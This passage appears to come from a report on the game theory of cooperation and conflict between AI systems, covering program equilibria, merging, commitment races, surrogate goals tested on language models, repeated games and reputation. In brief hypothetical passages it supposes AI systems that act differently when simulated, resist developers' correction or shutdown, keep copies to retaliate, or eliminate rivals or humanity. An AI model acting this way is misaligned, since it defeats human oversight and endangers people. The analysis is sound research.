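Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, so in one equilibrium A always cooperates and B cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives A 1.2 and B 2.4. A accepts this because B's program will defect if A submits any other program. Since players who can read each other's code can enforce many different deals, they still have to agree on which one to make.

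In the ten-period dispute, A could submit a program that gives B 40 in every period, and B would then have no reason to attack. This works only if the program B reads is the one that will run and A can't replace it in the second period, and B's ability to read the code doesn't guarantee either condition.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If one player's copy has an extra space, the two texts differ and both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Two developers who both want to cooperate could therefore fail because they hadn't agreed on the exact text beforehand.

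### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program would check what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's text is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches through every mathematical proof of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit DUPOC if its proof system proves only true statements.

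It is harder to see what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. The argument goes as follows:

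1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a short enough proof of S existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 for itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced this approach for agents with unlimited computing power, and the 2016 paper extended it to agents that can search for proofs only up to a fixed length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

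The same logic can also lead programs to defect. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find proof that the other will defect will both find that proof and defect. This happens even though their rule seems more generous than DUPOC, because the prediction that the programs try to prove becomes self-fulfilling.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids proofs altogether. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it, and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of simply cooperating, so the chain ends. At ε = 0.05, it averages 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. An opponent that cooperates with probability q gets an average of

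1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

As long as ε is below ½, the opponent's payoff is highest when it always cooperates. It then gets 2, compared with 1.1 for always defecting at ε = 0.05. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs, so developers don't need to choose the same method.

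With three players, simulation may never finish, because if each program simulates the other two, each run starts almost two new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which they use to coordinate when they stop. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

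### How much real AI systems could see

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulating an opponent requires only a working copy of it, but few developers would want to give a rival a copy of their system, since the rival could search it for weaknesses. The copy would also have to behave as the original does, and a system that could tell when it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality.

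In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said he also wonders what programs one could really prove things about. He and the host, Daniel Filan, both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents having good reasons to believe certain things about each other. It is an open question whether the results still hold when those reasons fall short of proof.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for which program it faces, perhaps because it knows only that the other comes from the same company. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread. Partial transparency may therefore help programs cooperate, though the experiments used small programs rather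 than neural networks.

Language models can at least read one another's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled almost every other name in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

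The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first match, relying instead on how the opponent had played. The researchers also modelled which kinds of agent would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents told to avoid deception could take over, but so could agents told to deceive. In a game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score always took over.

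This is weak evidence about commitment. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the agents could have cooperated for fear of retaliation even without transparency. The programs were also binding for only one match. Nobody could read the model that wrote them, and it could write different ones for the next match.

### Merging two systems into one

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has suggested a more radical way for AI systems to make a deal binding, which is to merge. In *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to a mailing list, he compared AI systems to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a new system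 to pursue both their goals. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he wrote that AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than humans can, and gave merging as one example.

The simplest version gives the new system the objective

U = w · u_A + (1 − w) · u_B,

where u_A and u_B are the original objectives and w is the weight on A's. Once the new system controls everything that A and B controlled, there is no separate A left to break the deal.

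A and B would still have to bargain over w. They would also have to agree on a common scale, because multiplying u_A by 1,000 has the same effect as giving A far more weight. Even then, if each side values its share of the 100 in proportion to the share's size, the merged system will give everything to the side with the larger weight. To get a 60–40 division, they would have to write that division, or a lottery, into the agreement.

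A more basic objection is that today's AI systems learn their goals in training and don't store them as a formula. A neural network's goals may be so mixed up with its knowledge and reasoning that nobody can separate them. A defender could reply that the systems don't need a formula if they can isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, because they could then train the new system on a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. Systems whose goals are easy to separate might also do better than others, because they could merge.

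Once the goals were separated, B would still have to check that the part A handed over was genuine. A would have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared about the disputed issue, just as states have a reason to bluff before a war. If B couldn't read A's goals from its weights, merging would bring back the problem of private information.

A and B could try to avoid this by building the new system from scratch where both can watch, gradually handing over their resources, and then shutting themselves down. They would no longer need to inspect each other, but they would need to be sure that the new system would do what they had agreed, which could be just as hard if it also learned its goals in training. Human control is another obstacle, because a system that lets its developers correct it or shut it down can't easily merge with one that doesn't, unless one of them agrees to change.

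### Racing to commit

A system that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In the dispute over 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so peace saves 20. Suppose they split that saving equally if neither commits to anything, so that A gets 60 and B gets 40.

Suppose A can bind itself to fight unless it gets 68. B would get 32 by accepting and 30 by fighting, so it accepts. If A couldn't bind itself, it would be bluffing, since it would rather take 60 than fight. B can likewise bind itself to fight unless it gets 48, which leaves A with 52. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 116, and they fight.

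| | B waits | B commits to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60, 40 | 52, 48 |
| A commits to 68 | 68, 32 | 50, 30 |

This is a game of chicken in which committing is the equivalent of driving straight on. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, before it has learned much about the other. It may even have a reason to avoid finding out what the other has done, because an agent known to respond sensibly to demands encourages others to make them. Researchers call this a commitment race.

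In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits with probability 0.8, and they go to war 64 per cent of the time. A averages 53.6 and B averages 33.6, barely more than they would get if war were certain. Larger demands make war more likely. If each side demanded only 5 more than its equal-savings share instead of 8, each would commit half the time, and the chance of war would be 25 per cent.

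These figures don't predict how often AI systems would fight. The two systems might settle on an equilibrium in which only one side commits, or one might be clearly faster than the other. But the example shows that reliable commitment can make war more likely, even between agents that know each other's payoffs and could enforce any peaceful deal.

Letting programs read each other's source code doesn't automatically prevent the race to move first. In the AXRP interview, Filan and Oesterheld describe moving first as a kind of one-way transparency, in which one player shows its program and the other responds. Two programs that read each other at the same time could avoid a clash, but only if at least one was written to give way, and each player would prefer that the other's program did so.

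### Disclosing information on conditions

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have proposed a remedy for conflicts caused by private information. In their proposal, an agent's program discloses what the agent knows only if the other agent's program will use the information in an agreed way.

The earlier take-it-or-leave-it example shows how this could help. There, A demanded 90 without knowing whether war would cost B 10 or 30, so they fought whenever the cost was 10, which was 40 per cent of the time. With conditional disclosure, they could instead proceed as follows:

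1. A submits a program that will demand 69 if B's cost is 10 and 89 if it is 30.
2. B's program reads A's and confirms that these are the only demands it can make.
3. B's program reveals B's true cost, with evidence that A's program can check.
4. A's program makes the matching demand, and B accepts.

If B's cost is 10, it gets 31 instead of the 30 it would get from war. If its cost is 30, it gets 11 instead of 10. A's average rises from 74 to 81, and A and B never fight.

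The condition protects B, because A could demand the full 90 if B revealed without any condition that its cost was 30. Conditions matter even more when the information would help an opponent fight. Japan couldn't explain its plan of attack to Russia in 1904 without weakening the attack, but a program could reveal such a plan to another program that was unable to use it in a war.

This remedy assumes that each side can verify the other's program, that neither can change its program after learning the secret, and that the secret can be checked. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. How much B would lose in a war depends partly on what B cares about, and if nobody can read that from B's weights, B could still claim that it would lose 10. Even agents that know everything about each other could still race to commit first.

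### Safe Pareto improvements

A and B could respond to a commitment race by agreeing to settle clashes by the lottery described earlier, with the same odds as the war. That would change the bottom-right cell of the table from 50, 30 to 60, 40. But each side would then do better by committing, whatever the other did, so both would commit and end up with the lottery. A would refuse this agreement if it had expected B to back down, because it would give up 68 for an average of 60.

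In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements to deal with this difficulty. These agreements leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however it would have gone, so the players don't have to agree on what would have happened without the agreement.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on the game of chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so the researchers assume it will never concede. Before they play, the players agree to choose between the words "dare" and "swerve" in a harmless substitute game, and to let the words determine what they really do.

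| Choices | Original payoffs | Substitute payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 concedes and player 1 gives player 2 3 units of its payoff of 8, which produces the payoffs of 5 and 3. If both say "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

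Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between payoffs, so the players have the same strategic reasons as before. For instance, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six in either game. But no outcome is worse for either player than in the original game, and most are better.

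The dispute over 100 is harder to improve, because every peaceful outcome already shares out the whole 100. Only war wastes anything, and simply making war less costly would change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. Suppose A and B agree that, if they clash, they will settle it by lottery and each pay 10 to an investor. A clash is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so their incentives don't change. If the chance of a clash is 64 per cent, the right to the combined payment of 20 is worth 12.8, and A and B can sell it to the investor in advance for 6.4 each. They then bargain as before, but each ends up with 6.4 more whatever happens.

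Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, with an outsider of this kind, improvements exist in almost any game that isn't constant-sum. A real investor would have to worry that A and B would take the money and then secretly agree never to clash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that can "renegotiate." Each program computes what it would have done by default. If the combined result would be wasteful, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players. Neither player does worse than under the default programs, but players who expect to renegotiate might choose more aggressive defaults.

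All these methods require binding agreements, and payments between the players also require something that both value. The substitute game requires the players to play it exactly as they would the original. A player who dared more often because crashes had become rarer would undermine the guarantee.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that one side can adopt alone. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the owner's AI agent agrees to leave the local market. The owner could have made the agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

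For a surrogate goal to work, the rival has to believe that the agent has it and choose the harmless threat, even though both threats are equally good for the rival. The owner could give the rival a reason to prefer the harmless threat by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one, but this could backfire if the rival didn't understand the arrangement.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with equally costly threats of both kinds, and compared how often the models gave in to each. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old.

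Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. One was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on responses to ordinary threats, so that it responded to surrogate threats in the same way. The other was to split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This kept it from reasoning that burnt money would do its user no harm.

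The researchers also tested whether the models would start protecting money for its own sake, using 1,216 situations in which somebody might burn money without threatening anyone. The three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The method often failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

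These results suggest that developers could get the target of a threat to respond as a surrogate goal requires, at least when it can only give in or refuse. The experiment didn't include a second AI system that chose which threat to make, so it couldn't test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. A target in a real conflict also has more ways to respond. For example, it might answer the attack with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

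## When repeated interaction sustains cooperation

Agents that can't commit themselves to an agreement may still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. If B takes more than its agreed share of computing capacity today, A can do the same tomorrow, and B may lose more from the end of cooperation than it gained. This works without contracts or readable source code, but only if the agents expect to keep interacting for long enough and the victim survives to respond.

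### The cooperation threshold

Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. The calculation is the same for an agent that is certain to play again but values each later round at δ times the one before, so δ can also represent patience.

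Both agents follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating therefore pays if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. At δ = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 12.

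A harsher punishment could not lower this threshold, because an agent that always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever its partner does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that in a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, the only equilibrium below ½ is for both players to defect in every round.

### The folk theorem

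The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs they could reach through some pattern of play, provided each player gets more than it could if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Tennenholtz's programs can read each other's code, which lets them support almost the same outcomes in a single round, without the need for patience.

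The threats also have to be credible, meaning the players would want to carry them out when the time came. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is the best response to a partner that defects. In other games, punishing a defector may hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin's two players therefore punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either player fails to do its part, the punishment starts again.

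With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition that lets the group reward each player separately for punishing a defector. Three agents whose payoffs were always identical would not meet this condition, because two of them couldn't hurt the third without hurting themselves equally. The players must also be able to see what the others have done.

The folk theorem establishes which outcomes patient agents can sustain, but not which one they will reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is, because an agent whose partner always defects gains nothing by cooperating. Many unequal arrangements are equilibria too. For example, A might defect in every third round while B always cooperates, with any other departure leading to permanent defection. A then averages 2.33 per round and B averages 1.33. B has more reason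 to break this deal than an equal one, so it holds only if δ is at least about 0.83.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had a computer play them against one another. According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), he received 14 entries and ran games of 200 moves. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

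Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in any single match. It gets ahead in a round only by defecting against a cooperator, which it never does unless its partner has already done the same to it. It won on total points because it cooperated with other cooperative strategies and lost little to the rest.

Tit for Tat's success depended partly on which other strategies were entered. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the surviving original programs, and Tit for Tat won again. But the original field was especially favourable to it, and it was hard for newer strategies to displace as long as those entries were in the majority. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across a wide range of conditions. The tournaments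 are good evidence that a strategy that cooperates but retaliates against defection can do well without a central authority, but not that Tit for Tat is the best way for an AI system to treat an unknown rival.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for Tat works badly when players make mistakes. If A defects once by accident, B copies the defection in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting until one makes another mistake. Over a long enough game, two such players average 1.5 per round, however rare their mistakes, compared with 2 if they never made any.

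A more forgiving strategy cooperates with some probability g after its partner defects. But forgiveness weakens deterrence. In this game, cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Against Tit for Tat, cooperating now earns back 2 in the next round. Against the forgiving version, it adds only 2(1 − g) on average, because the partner might have cooperated anyway. Cooperation therefore pays if

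δ(1 − g) ≥ ½.

At δ = 0.9, an agent can forgive up to 44 per cent of defections before its partner does better by always defecting.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* also describes "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats its last move if that earned a high payoff and otherwise switches. Two players using this strategy recover quickly from a mistake. The accidental defector gets 3 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation. With the payoffs used here, however, the strategy is too lenient. A deliberate defector gets 3 and then 1, instead of 2 and 2, so it gains slightly whenever it values present payoffs more than future ones.

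Cooperation is harder to sustain through repeated interaction in larger groups. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that one player among many has very little control over the others. If it defects to punish one of them, it also hurts those that cooperated, and they may mistake the punishment for an attack.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can dictate how the two share the gains, which researchers had mostly assumed for decades was impossible. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player can enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs with a strategy that depends only on the previous round.

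Suppose A cooperates with probability 0.8 if B cooperated in the last round, and always defects if B defected. If B always cooperates, B averages 1.6 and A averages 2.2. If B always defects, both end up with 1. Whatever B does, A's long-run gain over 1 is twice B's. If B is patient and takes A's strategy as given, it should cooperate every time, even though this helps A more than it helps B.

An agent that learns to make the best of its partner's behaviour is therefore especially easy to exploit. A partner that refuses to adapt gains the advantage, much as the stubborn bargainers described earlier did.

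But extortion does badly against itself. Two agents that both used A's strategy would eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. An extortioner and a Tit for Tat player would also end up defecting permanently. If A is learning as well, it would do better to cooperate fully with such a partner and get 2. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea with "unbending" strategies, which make a fair split the extortioner's most profitable choice.

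This remedy depends on the extortioner wanting a high payoff for itself. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion persisted when players earned a bonus for beating their partners. AI systems rewarded for outperforming a rival might be equally hard to discipline.

### When a defection can eliminate the victim

So far, the victim of a defection has always been able to retaliate. In a conflict between powerful AI systems, the first serious defection might destroy the other system's hardware or give the attacker permanent control of it.

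To illustrate the difference this makes, suppose that a defection against a cooperator eliminates the victim with probability q. The winner then gets 3 per round for as long as the game lasts. If the victim survives, both defect for ever, as before. The attacker expects

3 + δ[3q + (1 − q)]/(1 − δ),

and cooperating is at least as good as attacking if

δ(1 − q) ≥ ½.

| Chance that a defection eliminates the victim | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
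|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 or more | None |

Once q reaches ½, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation, because the threat of retaliation protects an agent only if the agent is likely to survive long enough to retaliate.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and they depend on the survivor's payoff. If the survivor got 5 per round, because it could take over everything the loser owned, cooperation would fail once q reached ¼. If it got only 2, because it had lost a useful trading partner, sufficiently patient agents could cooperate at any q below 1.

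If one AI system eliminated another, that would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. But the same reasoning applies if humanity is the cooperator that an attack might eliminate. People could also suffer as bystanders in a fight between two systems.

### Longer futures and more conflict

In the original game, a longer future always helps cooperation, but it can hurt cooperation when the gains from victory last, because the winner has more time to enjoy them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two sides may fight even though they know each other's strength and could save the costs of war by settling. If doing better than a rival today means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of war compound. A side that settles gets a share of what is available now but gives up its chance of a permanent advantage, and that chance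 is worth more the more the future matters.

Adding a fixed penalty for attacking to the elimination example shows this effect. At q = 0.6, attacking yields 2.8 more than cooperating when δ is 0.9, and 20.8 more when δ is 0.99. If an attack also lowers the attacker's payoff by 10, the less patient agent cooperates and the more patient one attacks.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, found the same pattern in a more detailed model. In every period, two countries choose how heavily to arm, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total arms. They can then divide a resource in proportion to their arms or fight over it, which destroys part of it. When neither country can eliminate the other, the usual logic holds, and they can live in peace without arms if δ is at least 2/3.

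The researchers then gave the winner of a war an occasional chance to wipe out the loser permanently, at a cost. They compare this to an investment, because the winner bears the cost once and receives the whole resource in every later period. If the cost is low enough, unarmed peace is never an equilibrium. Sufficiently patient countries fight as soon as the opportunity arises.

If wiping out the other country is expensive, countries can sustain unarmed peace only if they are patient, but not too patient. For example, suppose the resource is worth 1 per period, a war destroys half of that period's resource, and a wipe-out costs 5. The countries can then sustain unarmed peace only if their discount factor δ is between about 0.67 and 0.82.

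Unarmed peace is unusually fragile in this model because of the assumption that an unarmed country loses to any armed one, however small the attacker's force. A real attacker would need enough strength to overcome geography, surprise and improvised resistance. The effect of patience doesn't depend on this assumption, and it also appears in the simpler example. It matters for AI systems because many of them might have goals that extend far into the future.

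### Patience and hard bargaining

Even when no party can eliminate another, patience may delay cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states must first agree on a deal and then enforce it. A long future helps with enforcement, but it also makes the terms more important, because the states will live with them for longer.

In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both bear the costs of having no agreement in the meantime. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

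(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the first state's shares under the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means great patience. If the deals give the first state 60 or 40 per cent and each state loses 0.1 per year, the expected delay is 2 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 20 years at a rate of 1 per cent.

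Fearon thought this might explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than a theory about cheating alone. In this example, the two sides lose the same share of the discounted benefits of a deal by waiting at either discount rate, because more patient states mind each year of delay less. But bystanders would live through a standoff ten times as long.

In the model, agents also have no incentive to negotiate seriously if they expect that no deal will be enforceable, so they may not bargain at all.

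### A foreseeable end

If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting then. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect from the start. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models in social dilemmas, therefore treats it as crucial that the players don't know when the game will end.

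Fudenberg and Maskin note that, in practice, people often cooperate in games with a distant but known end. One explanation is that they aren't sure their partners are strictly rational. In a two-round game, cooperating in the first round lowers A's payoff by 1 in that round but raises it by 2 in the second if B always plays Tit for Tat. A should therefore cooperate in the first round if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to play Tit for Tat. In a longer game, a much smaller probability can be enough, because even a selfish B gains by imitating Tit for Tat until near the end.

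Small doubts about a partner's rationality don't guarantee cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that such doubts can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, depending on the kind of doubt.

An AI system might know which round is its last because its developers have announced when they will replace it. It would still have a reason to protect the relationship if its successor would share its goals. Sustaining cooperation through repetition also depends on the same agents continuing to meet, because a defector that can move on to a new partner can avoid facing its old one again.

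Growing inequality of power can create a last round even when both agents survive. In the basic game, B's cooperation is worth 2 to A. If A becomes so capable that B's cooperation is worth only b, the minimum δ at which A will cooperate rises to 1/b. At b = 1.25, δ must be at least 0.8. Once b falls to 1, A gains nothing from mutual cooperation and defects however patient it is.

If both agents can predict the round in which A will no longer need B, neither has reason to cooperate in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. If they can't predict it, but there is a chance h in each round that A outgrows its need for B, cooperation requires δ(1 − h) ≥ ½. Rapid and unpredictable progress by one developer could therefore undermine cooperation between its systems and others well before its systems pulled ahead.

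### Very fast interaction

Speed can help cooperation, because a round in these models is the time an agent needs to notice a defection and respond. Suppose a relationship has a 60 per cent chance of ending within a year. Agents that take a year to detect defection have a δ of 0.4, too low for cooperation, but agents that detect it within a month have a δ of about 0.93. Similarly, in Fearon's model, halving the time it takes to detect a violation does as much for enforcement as halving the discount rate.

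The benefit depends on detecting defection as quickly as it happens. An AI system that could disable a rival in seconds, before the rival or its operators noticed, would in effect have a high q. Speed also makes mistakes more dangerous, since two systems playing something like Tit for Tat could exchange thousands of retaliations before a person could intervene. Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another as one of the main risk factors for groups of AI agents.

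### Whether deterrence restores the repeated game

A potential victim can try to deter an attack even if it wouldn't survive one. At q = 0.6, patience alone can't sustain cooperation. But if an eliminated victim has a 25 per cent chance of eliminating its attacker too, so that the attacker gets nothing after the first round, cooperation can be sustained for any δ of at least 0.8. AI systems could make such retaliation possible by keeping copies in several places or by setting it up in advance.

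A failed attack could also leave the attacker worse off than a return to mutual defection would. If a failed attacker were eliminated, the condition would become δ(1 − q) ≥ ⅓, and patient agents could cooperate as long as q was below ⅔.

Uncertainty about who would win is a less reliable deterrent. An attacker that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should act as if q were 0.5, so the uncertainty alone doesn't make attacking less attractive. It does deter an agent that dislikes risk or has reason to suspect hidden defences. But uncertainty also allows misjudgements that can start a war between agents that would both have preferred a deal.

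How well deterrence works depends on whether technology favours attackers or defenders. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models states that arm in every period, and finds that peace can give way to war as the balance moves from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one. Nobody yet knows where advanced AI systems would fall on that scale. They may be easy to attack through software, but they are easy to copy and hard to destroy completely.

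Fearon (2018) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that a state that arms to deter others gets less out of peace, because it has to keep paying for the arms. Attacking then becomes more attractive by comparison, so its rivals need more arms to deter it, which lowers the value of peace for them too. Two AI systems might avoid war in this way for a long time while diverting more and more computing capacity and energy to guarding against each other.

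## What reputation adds, and when it fails

An agent that defects and then finds a new partner escapes retaliation from the old one, but the new partner may have heard about the defection and refuse to cooperate. Cooperation that depends on reputation in this way is called indirect reciprocity. A helps B, whom it may never meet again, because C will learn of it and be more willing to help A.

### How much others have to know

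Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, model a population whose members meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The same two almost never meet again, so direct retaliation plays no part. In the simplest version, an agent has a good name if it helped the last time it had the chance, and a bad name if it refused. "Discriminators" help everyone except those they know to have a bad name. If q is the chance of knowing a partner's name, discriminators can keep defectors out only if

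q > c/b.

To see why, suppose everyone else is a discriminator. An agent that refuses to help saves c but has a bad reputation until it next helps someone. In a long game, it will need help an average of once before then. The agent it asks knows about the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds help worth b. Refusing therefore saves c but loses qb on average.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2, so q has to be above 0.5. If the loss were only a tenth of the gain, q would only have to be above 0.1. Agents also need enough future meetings to benefit from a good reputation. With b = 2 and c = 1, the average number of rounds has to be above 3 if everyone's record is public, above 4.3 if q is 0.8, and above 11 if q is 0.6.

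People seem to behave roughly like this. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Swiss students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Everyone could see the recipient's past choices, and students who had helped others were more likely to receive help.

Reputation is less effective at sustaining cooperation in large groups. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten members saw each interaction, regardless of group size. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. AI systems might avoid this problem by sharing their logs with millions of others at once, if the logs are accurate.

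### When refusing a defector looks like defection

Suppose C never helps anyone, so B refuses to help C. D sees the refusal on B's record but not the reason for it, so D refuses to help B, and then E refuses to help D. An agent that wants a good name should therefore help everybody, including known defectors.

Defectors thrive among agents that help everybody. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, unconditional helpers spread by chance among the discriminators, who help only those with a good reputation. Defectors then exploited the unconditional helpers, and cooperation collapsed until discriminators took over again. Tewolde and colleagues describe unconditional cooperators as second-order free riders, because they leave the burden of punishing defectors to others.

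A better rule would take into account whom an agent refused. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every rule that assigns a good or bad name according to what an agent did, its own current name and its partner's name. There are 256 such rules. Only eight could sustain a high level of cooperation when agents sometimes made mistakes, and Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, analysed what these have in common. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four shared principles:

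- a good agent that helps another good agent keeps its good name;
- an agent that refuses to help a good agent gets a bad name;
- a good agent can refuse to help a bad one and keep its good name;
- a bad agent can recover its good name by helping a good one.

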